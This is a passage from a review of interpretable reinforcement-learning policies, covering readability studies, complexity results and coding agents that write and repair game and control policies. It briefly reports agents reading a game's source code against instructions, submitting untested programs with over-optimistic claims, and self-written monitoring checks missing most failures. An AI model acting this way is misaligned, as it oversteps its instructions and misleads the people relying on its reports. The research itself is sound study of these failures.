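In a 2025 comparison, Kohler and colleagues distilled about 40,000 policies for eight classic control tasks, four simulated robots and four Atari games. The policies were of 15 kinds: linear formulas, single-feature and oblique trees of 4 to 128 nodes, and very small networks. Trees were more readable than networks when the measure was the time taken to compute one action, but networks could be more readable than trees with a similar number of parameters when the measure was program size.

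No form of policy gave the best balance of readability and return on every task. A small network did best on LunarLander and a tree on Pong. Simpler policies did not always score lower. On LunarLander, the return held steady as policies became simpler, up to a point, and on Pong only policies above a minimum level of readability solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that keeping a policy simple can help it generalise. None of the policies reached the 2,000 points that counted as solving Seaquest, where the input has 180 numbers. The number of state features was the best predictor of how readable a good policy would be, accounting for 81 percent of the predictive importance for the time measure and 36 percent for program size.

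The study had no human participants and relies for support on its agreement with earlier user studies, which found, for example, that people understand trees more easily than equations. A processor can multiply two decimals almost as quickly as it can compare them, but a person can't. The measures also ignore names, so the unfolded MountainCar program, which refers to position and velocity as `s[0]` and `s[1]`, would score the same if nobody knew what they stood for.

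### What happens when people read policies

*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no standard way to test simulatability on people. Its survey counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. It also asked what would happen as one variable changed, which is closer to what someone editing a policy needs to know.

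The INTERPRETER user study relied on ratings instead. Kohler and colleagues showed 19 machine-learning practitioners four Pong policies, each produced by a different method. One was a set of polynomial equations over the last four observations, another was a list of rules, and INTERPRETER's was a tree program. Participants rated each policy from 0 to 10 on whether they could see which features mattered, whether they could follow how the policy chose an action, how much they trusted it and how easily they could correct it. INTERPRETER's program got the highest ratings.

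The result is weak evidence that people can read such programs. Participants were told they did not have to read the policies carefully, and the form had a field for their names. They did not have to predict an action, find a fault or make an edit. The study also included only one policy from each method, so it could not show how the ratings change with policy size.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the size of sets of if-then rules and checked participants' answers to questions about them. The rules concerned the food preferences or medicines of imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Participants answered three kinds of question: working out a recommendation from the rules, checking a given recommendation, and deciding whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether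 the recommendation was correct.

In two experiments, people answered questions about sets of 2, 5 and 10 rules. Each extra rule added about one second to the time they took to answer correctly, but the effect was statistically clear in only one of the two settings. A new concept, such as a named combination of conditions used elsewhere in the rules, added about six seconds. Repeating the same condition in more rules made little difference to the time.

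Giving a recurring combination of conditions its own name and definition did not help either. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the combination was written out inside the rules. Shortening a policy by adding derived features may therefore slow its readers down. But the aliens changed with every question, whereas someone who maintains one policy for months would have time to learn its vocabulary.

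Making the rule set larger did not significantly affect accuracy, but the type of question did. In the experiments on size, the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth as high when people were asked about a changed fact as when they were asked to work out a recommendation. Questions about a changed fact also took 14 to 21 seconds longer. A similar question, about what the four-rule DoorKey agent would do if the door were already open, would have revealed that agent's faults. People may be able to follow a policy's decisions accurately and still be poor at answering such questions.

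The participants' difficulty ratings mostly followed their response times, so high ratings like those for INTERPRETER may reflect how quickly people can read a policy more than how well they understand it. Lage and colleagues add that their participants, recruited online, earned more per hour by finishing quickly, which may have made them prefer the faster tasks.

The accuracy results probably make reading look easier than it is. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and excluded those who failed the practice questions, leaving 367 of the 900 recruited. They cite a house-price experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2017), in which people predicted the output of longer explanations less accurately. They also cite Hayete and Bienkowska (2004), who found that people preferred trees without oblique tests. INTERPRETER needs these tests to keep its programs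 short, so the shortest tree may not be the easiest to read.

More recent research has tested prediction on an actual game policy. In *ReShap*, 50 people received a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man and the feature values for four situations, and had to work out the action in each. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, had set the same kind of task for 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. The values in the newer paper's questions match the scale and the features of the tree in the earlier one. On that tree, the second question needs three comparisons:

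1. Feature 12 is 6,892.5, which is below 14,173.3, so go left.
2. Feature 4 is 765.0, which is below 2,304.7, so go left.
3. Feature 2 is 6,187.5, which is below 6,694.6, so choose action 7.

Anyone who can compare numbers can follow this tree to the correct answer without knowing what the features mean or which way action 7 moves Ms. Pac-Man. The tree passes Lipton's test of simulatability but fails his separate test of decomposability, which requires each part of a model, including its inputs, to have an intuitive explanation. A reader who can simulate the tree still couldn't tell whether it was pursuing the wrong goal. *ReShap* also prints its trees cut to a depth of three, but the scores it reports are for the full trees.

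*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) describes a setup that comes closer to testing whether a person can correct a policy. The person plays alongside an AI teammate whose policy is a tree, and after each round can edit the tree by adding or removing tests, choosing different features, or changing the actions or their probabilities. The team's performance in the next round can then show whether the edit helped.

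None of these experiments establishes a maximum readable size. Readers stayed accurate with ten rules, and Kohler and colleagues found and fixed a policy's reliance on the opponent's paddle in a program of six conditional statements. But Bastani and colleagues used a verification program to find the losing case in a Pong tree of only 31 nodes. Ringer and Tokic list user studies as future work to find out which measures of a tree correspond to human understanding.

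### Which questions a computer can answer

A policy that is too large for a person to read may still be easy for a computer to analyse. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare types of model by how much computation it takes to answer questions about a single decision. Their models have yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. The invented tree below decides whether a submarine should surface:

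```
if oxygen_low:
    if shark_above:      stay down
    else:                go up
else:
    if diver_aboard:
        if shark_above:  stay down
        else:            go up
    else:                stay down
```

Suppose there is plenty of oxygen, no diver is aboard and a shark is above, so the submarine stays down. How few of these facts would have to change for it to go up? A computer can find the answer by starting at the leaves and working out, for each test, the smallest number of changes that leads from there to "go up":

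1. At either shark test, the answer is 1, because the shark has to go.
2. At the diver test, the answer is 2. With no diver the submarine stays down, so one change puts a diver aboard and another removes the shark.
3. At the oxygen test, the answer is also 2. Leaving the oxygen alone leads to the diver test, which needs two changes. Making the oxygen low is one change, and removing the shark is another.

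So two facts must change. There must be no shark, and either the oxygen must be low or a diver must be aboard. The method visits each node once, so it remains fast for a tree with thousands of nodes. It relies on no path testing the same input twice, which is a condition in the definition used by Barceló and colleagues.

A reader may also want the shortest sufficient reason for a decision, which is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it whatever the other inputs are. Judging by the path, the submarine stays down because it has plenty of oxygen and no diver. Those two facts are sufficient, but so is the presence of the shark, which this path never tests. Finding the shortest reason can require comparing many branches, and it is hard even when the policy is a decision tree.

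The table gives the results of Barceló and colleagues for four questions. "Polynomial" means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For the other entries, no known polynomial method works in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The middle column covers the simplest kind of network, which compares one weighted sum with a threshold.

| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Single weighted sum | Multilayer network |
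|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs must change to reverse it? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs guarantee it? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the rest give "yes"? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Kohler and colleagues (2024) cite this work as showing that such questions can be answered in polynomial time for trees but not for multilayer networks. The claim about trees is true for three of the four questions, and the claim about networks depends on the widely held but unproven assumption that P and NP differ.

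The results describe the worst case for a class of models, so a particular network may be easy to analyse. If it has 20 yes-or-no inputs, a computer can try all 1,048,576 combinations. But larger networks tend to be harder in practice. In 2025, Kohler and colleagues generated 500 random questions per environment about whether a policy could choose certain actions in certain states. For their small networks, the time needed to prove that a policy could not choose those actions grew exponentially as the networks became less readable by their two measures.

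The advantage of trees also depends on how large a tree the task needs, because a method whose running time is polynomial in the size of the tree is little help if the tree is enormous. For example, a tree that computes whether an odd number of its 20 inputs are "yes" needs more than a million leaves, because every path has to test every input. A network with about 20 hidden units can compute the same function.

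Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computing time is the right definition of interpretability, and note that their questions concern single decisions, not a model's overall behaviour. Fast answers about a 9,757-node tree do not make the tree readable to a person, but they can reduce how much the person has to read. Someone who suspects that a Pong policy relies on the opponent can have a computer list every path that tests the opponent's paddle, and read only those. They still have to think of the question and judge whether each path is a mistake.

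## Coding agents that write and repair a policy as ordinary code

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing code and running programs. It can do much of the work of finding and correcting a policy's faults. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) describes having a coding agent write a game policy from scratch and then keep repairing it. The policy is ordinary code from the start, so there is no network to distil.

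Weng maintains EnvPool, a library that runs game environments, and wanted lightweight rule-based players to check that the games behaved correctly. The coding agent was OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4.

### The heuristic-learning loop

At first Weng simply asked Codex for a strategy that solves the Atari game Breakout, and the result was mediocre. A low score alone says little about what to fix. The program might have confused the buttons, misread the ball's position or followed a poor strategy, or the test itself might have been wrong. So the next request was for a whole cycle of work:

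1. Try each action and record how the observations change.
2. Write state detectors, meaning code that turns the raw observation into state features such as the ball's position.
3. Write a policy that uses these features.
4. Play full episodes and log the scores and settings.
5. Watch replays and read the last steps before a failure to locate the fault.
6. Edit the code.
7. Simplify it, rerun the earlier tests and return to step 4.

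Weng calls this heuristic learning. The coding agent maintains the policy along with the logs, tests, replays and notes on failed ideas. According to Weng, programmers gave up on large rule-based systems because they were too much work to maintain, as each new rule broke an old case until nobody dared to delete anything. A coding agent reduces this work, though it can only keep track of a limited number of interdependent rules.

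The idea of revising a policy this way is slightly older. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite Python policies for three Atari games after reading records of play. They supplied starter code and some strategy, such as aiming for valuable bricks in Breakout. Their Pong policy stalled at 7 points when the feedback came only from 400-step excerpts. It reached the maximum of 21 when the model also received the full-game score with a comment on it. By then the program had grown from 49 lines to 131.

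### Four versions of a Breakout policy

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle sideways to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Clearing two walls gives the maximum score of 864. Codex located the ball and paddle by colour on the screen, then searched the console's 128 bytes of memory for the ones that matched their positions. The policy read those bytes directly.

Its main rule predicts where the ball will come down, here in simplified form:

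```
steps    = (paddle_y - ball_y) / ball_vy
target_x = reflect(ball_x + ball_vx * steps) + offset
```

If the ball is 60 pixels above the paddle and falls 3 pixels per step, it will arrive in 20 steps. If it also moves 2 pixels to the right per step, the paddle should go 40 pixels to the right of the ball's current position. The `reflect` function folds the path back when it would cross a side wall. The first version scored 99, and a later one with the offset set to zero scored 387.

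At 387 points the policy was returning the ball reliably, so a programmer looking only at the score might have tried to make the returns more accurate. The replay showed a different problem. The ball had settled into a repeating route that hit no new bricks, and the paddle was keeping it there by always meeting it in the same way. Codex added a rule to break the loop:

```
if steps_since_reward >= 1024:
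    offset = next of (+12, -12, +6, -6)    # changes every 256 steps
else:
    offset = 0
```

When the policy hasn't scored for a long time, it aims the paddle a few pixels to one side of the ball's landing point. The ball then hits a different part of the paddle and leaves the loop. This change raised the score to 507.

The next fault involved fast balls that had already dropped to the paddle's level. The policy chased them by aiming at where they would be six steps later, which sent the paddle too far. One extra case shortened the lead to three steps:

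```
if ball_vy > 0.1 and ball_y <= paddle_y:  target_x = landing point + offset
elif ball_vy >= 3:                        target_x = ball_x + 3 * ball_vx   # new
else:                                     target_x = ball_x + 6 * ball_vx
```

When the ball moves 4 pixels sideways per step, the paddle now aims 12 pixels ahead of it instead of 24. The score rose to 839.

The last 25 points took more attempts, and many of the changes that Codex tried had no effect. The problem lay in the first repair. Late in the game, the sideways offset could pull the paddle away from a ball that was about to land. Codex made the offset shrink as the ball approached, but only after the first wall was gone, at 432 points:

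```
if score >= 432:
    offset = offset * min(steps / 8, 1)
```

One small change reduced a 12-pixel offset to 6 pixels when the ball was four steps away and to zero when it arrived. Another accounted for the paddle's one-step delay in responding to commands. The policy then scored 864 in each of three test games.

All these repairs are settings in one program, so anyone can switch off the later ones to get an earlier version back and check what each repair contributed. The evidence for the intermediate scores is limited, however, because Weng's commands for reproducing 387, 507 and 839 each run a single game with the same random seed.

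Codex then replaced the memory reader with code that finds the ball, paddle and bricks in the screen image. This version scored 310, then 428, and reached 864 after seven games and 14,504 steps. Codex had already worked out the landing rule, the loop breaker and the shrinking offset with access to the game's memory, so Weng warns against reading this as learning Breakout from images in 14,504 steps. The step count covers only the switch from memory to images as the source of state features, plus one adjustment that made the offset shrink throughout the game.

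### Walking robots and a hidden cost

Ant is a simulated robot with four legs and eight motors. Weng ruled out neural networks and asked for a record of every round, but didn't suggest a method. Codex began with a rhythmic gait that swings the left and right legs in opposite phase, which averaged about 2,291 points. Steering corrections and a more detailed swing raised the score to 3,162.

The largest gains came after Codex added a planner. At each step, the policy starts from the rhythmic gait, tries dozens of small random corrections in a simulator and carries out the first step of the best plan. After further tuning, the policy averaged 6,006 over five episodes. A policy of the same kind for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, averaged 11,837. Both scores are in the range Weng considers common for deep reinforcement learning.

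The planner makes the comparison with PPO uneven, because the program can use a simulator when it acts and a PPO network has none. One version tested 48 plans of eight steps each, or 384 simulated steps for every real one. The step count in the log apparently leaves out these simulated steps, since a test of five 1,000-step episodes added only 5,000 to it. The planner also makes the policy impossible to work through by hand. A person can read every line of the program, but would have to calculate 384 steps of physics to predict a single action.

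### 342 unattended runs on Atari

Weng then ran Codex on the standard set of 57 Atari games, three times per game with screen images and three times with the console's memory, for a total of 342 runs. Nobody gave it hints during the runs. Under the instructions, Codex could not use neural networks or look at the games' source code, and every step of play counted, including steps spent probing and debugging. After each new best score, Codex had to simplify the program and confirm that the score held.

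The table gives the median score across the games, scaled so that 1 is the human reference score. The PPO results come from two widely used implementations.

| Method | About 1 million steps | About 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, screen images | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Codex, console memory | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| PPO, OpenAI Baselines | Lower than both | 0.88 |
| PPO, CleanRL | Lower than both | 0.92 |

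Codex led early, but PPO had overtaken it by 10 million steps. With the better input type for each game, Codex's median at the end was 0.83, compared with 0.80 and 0.98 for the two PPO implementations. When Weng instead took the best single run for each game, Codex's median was 1.18, but picking the best of six runs afterwards favours Codex.

The comparison counts steps in the game but not the computation Codex used to read logs, watch replays and write code. Later studies suggest that this computation can be substantial. In *Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026), the coding agent with the best score spent 23 hours on 27 control tasks, while PPO needed about five. Saving steps matters most when each step takes a lot of time or resources, as with a physical robot or a slow simulation, and less in Atari, where steps run quickly.

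Results also varied widely between games, which the medians don't show. PPO was far ahead on Atlantis, Video Pinball, Up'n Down, Assault, Road Runner and Star Gunner. Codex did relatively well on Asterix, Bowling, Skiing and Tennis, among others. Montezuma's Revenge, which requires a long sequence of precisely timed moves, was a poor fit for if-else rules.

Weng expects complex perception to remain a limit, and can't imagine a coding agent recognising everyday photographs with plain Python and no neural network. Game screens are simpler, and Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 170 game tasks in *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*. The player sees only the screen, and the game doesn't pause. A model that revised a program between attempts made 47.8 percent progress on average, against 30.9 percent for a 2-billion-parameter neural network trained to choose the actions itself. Each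 run allowed at most eight one-minute attempts.

### Tests that the coding agent cannot see

A coding agent that keeps testing on the same episodes can overfit its policy to them. Early versions of one of Weng's policies, for the shooting game VizDoom, had separate branches for particular random seeds, but the final program did not. *EvoPolicyGym* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from Weng's post and introduces a benchmark that guards against such overfitting. The agent gets 128 training episodes per environment and decides when to use them. A server then picks the version that does best on 16 hidden cases and scores it on 32 other hidden cases.

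They tested four models in 16 environments. The table shows the hidden-test returns on DoorKey and BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot has to learn to walk.

| Model | BipedalWalker | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 248.9 | 0.986 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −15.8 | 0.983 |
| MiniMax-M3 | −80.9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −97.5 | 0 |
| Random actions | −101.0 | 0 |

On DoorKey, the policies by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 must have solved all 32 levels, because a single failure would have kept the average below 0.97. The other two models' policies solved none. On BipedalWalker, only GPT-5.5 wrote a policy that could walk.

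Each score comes from one run, which is a serious weakness because runs can differ widely. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, had coding agents write programs to play the hardest level of StarCraft II. Three sessions with the same model produced programs that won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 games. Claude Opus 4.7 might therefore have found a walking gait on another attempt. The gap on DoorKey is more convincing, because MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scored zero on the two other locked-door tasks.

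Wang and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of the comparison because 128 episodes are far too few for it to converge. They therefore compared coding agents only with one another and with random play.

Huang and Xiao also examined how coding agents test their own work when nobody runs a hidden test for them. They wrote a roguelike, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels, and let each agent decide when its program was finished. In 65 of the 91 sessions that the agent chose to end, it submitted its program without trying the final version on any new level. The agents' claims about their finished programs were usually too optimistic.

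To find out whether this affected the programs, Huang and Xiao paused sessions partway and continued each in two copies, one with the old test levels and one with new levels. With Claude Fable 5, the copy with new levels produced the better program in all nine completed pairs, by 12.4 percentage points on average. Two other models showed no clear effect. One already had near-perfect programs, and the other made little use of the tests. The result still suggests that a regression test catches more faults when some of its levels are new.

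### Readable controllers for fluid flow

Using fewer simulated steps matters more in flow control, because the simulations take a lot of computation. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) tests coding agents on 13 simulated problems in which jets, heaters or moving walls influence a fluid. The agents had the same total number of simulated steps as reinforcement learning. Their best policies beat the best reinforcement-learning policy on eight problems, matched it on two and fell short on three.

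The rules were stricter than Weng's. Policies could use only the observations and rewards available to the reinforcement-learning agents and couldn't copy the simulator to look ahead, so a planner like the one in the Ant policy would not have been allowed. Garnier and colleagues report that Codex used about $12 of computation per problem on the seven cheaper problems. OpenAI, which makes Codex, supported the experiments.

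In one problem, a thin film of liquid flows down a surface and five jets have to flatten the waves in it. For each jet, the policy looks at the flow just upstream and computes its average deviation from the desired value ($\mu$), the change along the stretch ($s$), the curvature ($\kappa$) and the deviation at the last point ($\ell$). It combines them into a description of the wave and turns that into a command for jet number $j$:

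$$\sigma_t = \mu_t - 0.58\,s_t + 0.92\,\kappa_t - 0.23\,\ell_t$$

$$a_t = -0.35 \times 0.95^{\,j} \times \sigma_{t-11} + 0.03$$

The command at step $t$ uses the wave's shape from 11 steps earlier, because a wave takes time to travel from the measured stretch to the jet. The policy then keeps the command between −1 and 1, ignores very small commands, and smooths the rest by mixing 16 percent of the new command with 84 percent of the previous one. Unlike the delay, the individual coefficients are hard to interpret.

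This made the policy easy to adapt when Garnier and colleagues doubled the number of jets. The coding agent kept the formula and changed a few numbers, including the delay, from 11 steps to 8, and the main coefficient, from 0.35 to 0.28. After about 500 episodes, the edited policy outperformed the best reinforcement-learning policy for ten jets.

They also removed parts of a policy to see whether each one did what its formula suggested. The policy reduces drag in a turbulent channel by nearly 40 percent, compared with about 30 percent for reinforcement learning. The policy measures how the flow at each point of a wall differs from the average for that wall. When they removed this comparison, the policy lost nearly all its benefit, which supports the view that relative differences matter rather than absolute speeds.

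Some of the policies are less readable. One policy, which uses jets to steady the flow around a cylinder, multiplies each sensor reading by a separate fitted weight and adds up the results. A long list of such weights is as hard to interpret as a layer of a network. This policy scored slightly below the best reinforcement-learning policy.

### Editing the structure or only the numbers

The ten-jet adaptation changed only numbers in the program, while the Breakout repairs mostly added new conditions. Wang and colleagues separated the two kinds of edit by stripping the numbers from each version of a program and checking whether the rest had changed. They counted an edit as a success if it gave a new best score on the hidden validation cases.

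On tasks that need new components, such as planning a route or finding the road in an image, the models differed mainly in how often their structural edits succeeded. The success rate was about 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 48 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, but only 3 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which made 132 such edits. On tasks where a simple controller is enough, GPT-5.5 did better by changing only the numbers. 61 percent of those edits succeeded, compared with 38 percent of its structural edits. BipedalWalker is one of these tasks, but tuning helps only once the program contains some kind of gait. Zheng and colleagues found a similar trade-off on their 27 tasks, where structural edits succeeded slightly less often but usually brought larger gains.

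Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, give the two jobs to different methods when it helps. A language model writes the structure of the policy, and an automatic search can fit the numbers. For Atari, the language model handles both. In Pong, one of its policies was losing by 8 points because it steered the paddle to the ball's current height and kept arriving late. After reading a record of the game, the model changed the target:

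```
before:  target_y = ball_y
after:   target_y = ball_y + 5 * ball_vy
```

It also made the paddle start moving when it was 4 pixels from the target instead of 8. In the next game the policy won by 18 points. The model made both changes at once, so the result does not show how much each one helped.

This method scored higher than PPO on all six Atari games in the study when PPO had 100,000 steps of training. With 20 million steps, PPO scored higher on Pong, Breakout and Freeway, and lower on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. These figures use the best episode from each run, which overstates the typical performance of a method whose results vary a lot. In 72 percent of episodes the policy scored below the best so far, so the system has to keep a copy of its best version.

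Ahmed and colleagues used Flappy Bird to test how well a policy can be repaired by changing only its numbers. They wrote three policies for the normal game and then altered its physics in eight ways. All three kept flying under stronger gravity, under air resistance and through narrower gaps. Where a policy failed, refitting its numbers while leaving the rest of the program unchanged restored full survival in three of five cases. Refitting could not repair a policy after gravity was reversed, because that requires different rules.

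For simulated robots, the language model lists quantities that might matter, such as body posture or a repeating timing signal, and the search fits a weight from each quantity to each motor. The HalfCheetah policy scored 3,959, about a third of the score of Weng's planning policy, and ran 212 metres in 1,000 steps. The Hopper policy scored 1,155 but moved only 1.46 metres. Hopper gives a reward for every step without a fall, so a policy can score well while hardly moving.

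### Whether the coding model already knows the game

Atari games and the standard control tasks are old and well documented, and many have public solutions. A language model may recall one of these instead of working out a solution from feedback. For example, in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Claude was asked for a LunarLander policy and reproduced the one published with the Gymnasium software library. The two policies agreed on 88 to 95 percent of actions.

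Zheng and colleagues treat this knowledge as an advantage and describe the language model as a teacher that passes on what it knows about a task to a small program. Their best configuration averaged 0.728 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.656 for PPO trained for up to a million steps per task. Five of the ten models they tested beat PPO, which they trained with only one random seed.

Someone who needs a working policy may not care where the knowledge came from. The source matters more for the claim that editing code takes fewer steps than reinforcement learning, because PPO starts with no knowledge of the game. It also affects how well the method should work on an unfamiliar task. Weng's mediocre first attempt at Breakout suggests that recall alone was not enough for that game, but Codex may still have drawn on published strategies when choosing its repairs.

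Huang and Xiao's roguelike is a better test because they wrote it themselves and never published it. Programs written in one attempt, without playing the game, cleared at most 27 percent of the hidden levels on average, even with the best model. When the coding agents could play and revise, success rose by 10 to 78 percentage points depending on the model, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.9 percent. Most of its skill must therefore have come from testing and editing, although knowing other roguelikes probably helped. In 30 of 292 sessions the agent read the game's source code despite instructions discouraging it, but these sessions did no better than the rest.

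The same study extends the method to much larger games. GPT-6 Astra's programs won all 48 test games of Civilization, a strategy game about building an empire, against one built-in opponent at normal difficulty. In StarCraft II, a coding agent investigated a win that had taken almost all the allowed time. It replayed the game with extra logging and found that the army had no record of where the enemy's buildings were and wandered instead of attacking. The agent added a systematic search of the map, and the next win took 67 percent less time.

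In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 12 games from a Tsinghua University programming competition that introduces a new game each year. The agents received the rules and competed against 1,920 archived programs by human contestants. Claude Opus 5.5 took first place in six games, and no model did so in the other six. Five of its first places were in the six games with the shortest rules, and one was in the six with the longest.

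In the resource game Dorado, the model GLM-5.3 improved its program from 41st place to 2nd. One fault was that the program counted dead heroes as still working in its mines, so it sent living heroes elsewhere. GLM-5.3 added a check for whether each hero was alive and increased the penalty for sending several heroes to the same mine. These changes moved the program from 35th place to 29th. Concentrating upgrades on two heroes later moved it from 14th to 3rd.

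Yang and colleagues tripled the number of matches GLM-5.3 could use for testing in four games where it had done poorly. Its best program improved in two of the games and stayed the same in the other two, but did not reach first place in any.

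## Why repeated repairs to policy code break other behaviour or miss the fault

The coding agents could tell from the score when an edit to a game policy did not help, and could then go back to their best version. A policy already in use is harder to repair. Someone has to notice that it is failing, find the cause, change the code and make sure everything else still works. In recent experiments, repairs went wrong at each of these steps.

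### Noticing the fault

Once a program runs unattended, a fault can persist until the program itself raises an alarm. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) tested whether programs written by coding agents raise such alarms. The agents first improved their programs in five domains, including the Atari games Seaquest and Kangaroo, as well as AppWorld, where programs compile a daily report from simulated apps. The researchers then froze each program and changed its environment in ways that left the task possible. They counted a program as failed if it kept less than half its original score.

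The agents had instructions to state what each rule relies on and to add a check that runs at every step. In the games, a check raises an alarm when events contradict it at least three times and more often than they confirm it. Codex's checks missed 52 percent of the failures in Seaquest, 55 percent in Kangaroo, 64 percent in a server-management task and 89 percent in AppWorld. They caught every failure only in the survival game Craftax, which had just eight.

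A correct check can miss a failure if the event it tests never happens. One Seaquest program checked that the number of divers on board rose by one whenever the submarine touched a diver. When the researchers changed the game so that divers swam away, the submarine never touched one again, so the check had nothing to test. Rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to zero, and no alarm went off in ten episodes. A much simpler rule, which raises an alarm when rescues fall below half their usual number, missed only 7 percent of Seaquest failures.

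The agents could repair most of these faults once someone started a repair session. In these forced sessions, Codex could run and revise its program in the changed environment but wasn't told what had changed. It repaired 69 of the 77 Seaquest failures that had raised no alarm, and all 55 such failures in AppWorld. A repair counted as successful if it restored at least half the original score, though the repaired Seaquest programs averaged 81 percent of it.

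Cao and colleagues then added a paragraph to Codex's instructions and had it write new programs. The paragraph explained that the program would run alone and that the agent would be called back only if a check failed. The table compares these "informed" programs with new ones written under the standard instructions.

| Programs by Codex | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | Fixed in forced repair sessions | False alarms in unchanged runs |
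|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, standard | 90 | 69% | Not tested | 6% |
| Seaquest, informed | 84 | 6% | Not tested | 10% |
| AppWorld, standard | 112 | 95% | 112 | 0% |
| AppWorld, informed | 122 | 0% | 122 | 0% |

All 16 informed Seaquest programs set a deadline for making progress with rescues, and none of the standard ones did. Without these deadlines, the informed programs would have missed 70 percent of failures. An AppWorld program can't observe whether its report is correct, so the informed ones obtained the same information in two ways and compared the results. This made them about three times as long, and their reports were correct on 96 percent of unchanged days instead of 100 percent.

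The standard programs probably lacked such checks because the improvement process kept whichever version scored best, and a check that might catch a future failure does not raise the current score. The missing checks reduced output in simulated ten-day deployments of AppWorld programs that failed after a change. Standard programs delivered 36 percent of their normal number of correct reports, while informed ones delivered 90 percent.

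Even with the extra paragraph, three open models still missed 84 to 100 percent of their AppWorld failures. Telling Codex to monitor every kind of object and the range of every number backfired, because its monitors then raised alarms in 99.8 percent of unchanged Seaquest episodes. The exact miss rates are uncertain because a few changes caused most of the failures.

### Finding the cause

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) distinguishes diagnosis, the editor's written account of a failure, from repair, which means that the agent now succeeds at a task it used to fail. An editor can identify the correct cause without repairing the failure, or repair it without understanding the cause.

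The study measures whether seeing a particular failure helps the editor fix that failure. For each edit, it computes

$$d = Y(e) - \bar{Y}(\mathcal{F} \setminus \{e\})$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of tasks that the old agent failed, and $e$ is the failed task shown to the editor. $Y$ is 1 for a task that the edited agent solves and 0 otherwise, and the bar means an average. If the edited agent solves the shown task and two of ten other failed tasks, $d$ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The shown task is chosen at random, so $d$ should average about zero if the feedback makes no difference.

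The measure was first applied to public logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents rewrite their own code. Of 145 edits, 12 repaired the task that had prompted them, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The system's best agent still scored 0.50 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. In simulations where the average edit had no effect, keeping the better versions was enough to reach a median score of 0.51. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that an agent is repairing the faults it examines. The edits may still have been useful, because they were meant to be general improvements, and an edit that fixes every failure equally has a $d$ of zero.

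In a more controlled experiment by He, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, revised its own written instructions after seeing a wrong answer. One planted rule told it to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where only "5" counted as correct. The model mentioned the rule in 7 of 12 diagnoses, but in six of these it wrongly claimed that the agent had not followed the rule. None of the 12 edits removed the fault, and two stated the rule more firmly. Another planted rule told the model to round results to the nearest ten. In five of six diagnoses, the model recognised that the agent had rounded when it should not have, and all five resulting edits corrected the answer.

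Larger models also misdiagnose failures. In *HuGo* (Choi, Ye and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 wrote code to steer a humanoid robot and revised it using recorded positions and video frames from a failed run. In one simulated task, the robot had to lift a box from a stand, but its arms often knocked the box off as they approached. The model detected the fall but did not link it to the arms' approach, so its edits never addressed the cause. A short hint about the geometry raised success from 24.9 to 72.3 percent, which shows that the code could express the right movement but the model had failed to diagnose the fault.

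The same method worked well when a physical robot kept missing a button. The model identified that the hand was stopping a few centimetres short and aimed it further in. It later increased this margin and held the press for longer. Three accepted edits raised success from 20 to 90 percent, over ten trials per version. This fault was probably easier to find because the gap between hand and button is visible at the moment of failure, whereas the box falls because of an earlier movement.

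### Changing the code

An edit can fix its target and still make the agent worse. When the instructions in He's experiment contained no planted rules, 14 of 27 edits fixed the failed question they targeted, about twice the rate at which they fixed other failed questions. But average accuracy fell by 19 percentage points because the edits also broke 31 percent of the previously correct answers. More than half of these broken answers ran past the length limit, used the wrong format or had no answer line. Most of the edits had rewritten or dropped a line that controlled the length and format of every answer.

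In a later experiment, the editor could not change that line, and Qwen's edits broke only 5 to 7 percent of correct answers. The experiments also differed in other ways, but the result suggests that the editable part should not include anything that all behaviour depends on.

Limiting an edit to one section slightly reduced the damage for Qwen but increased it for another small model, Phi-4-mini. In an agent that answers questions by writing short programs, editing only the part at fault raised accuracy by 11.2 points, compared with 4.4 for rewriting everything. However, the experimenter had used the correct code to identify that part; someone repairing a real agent would have to find it first.

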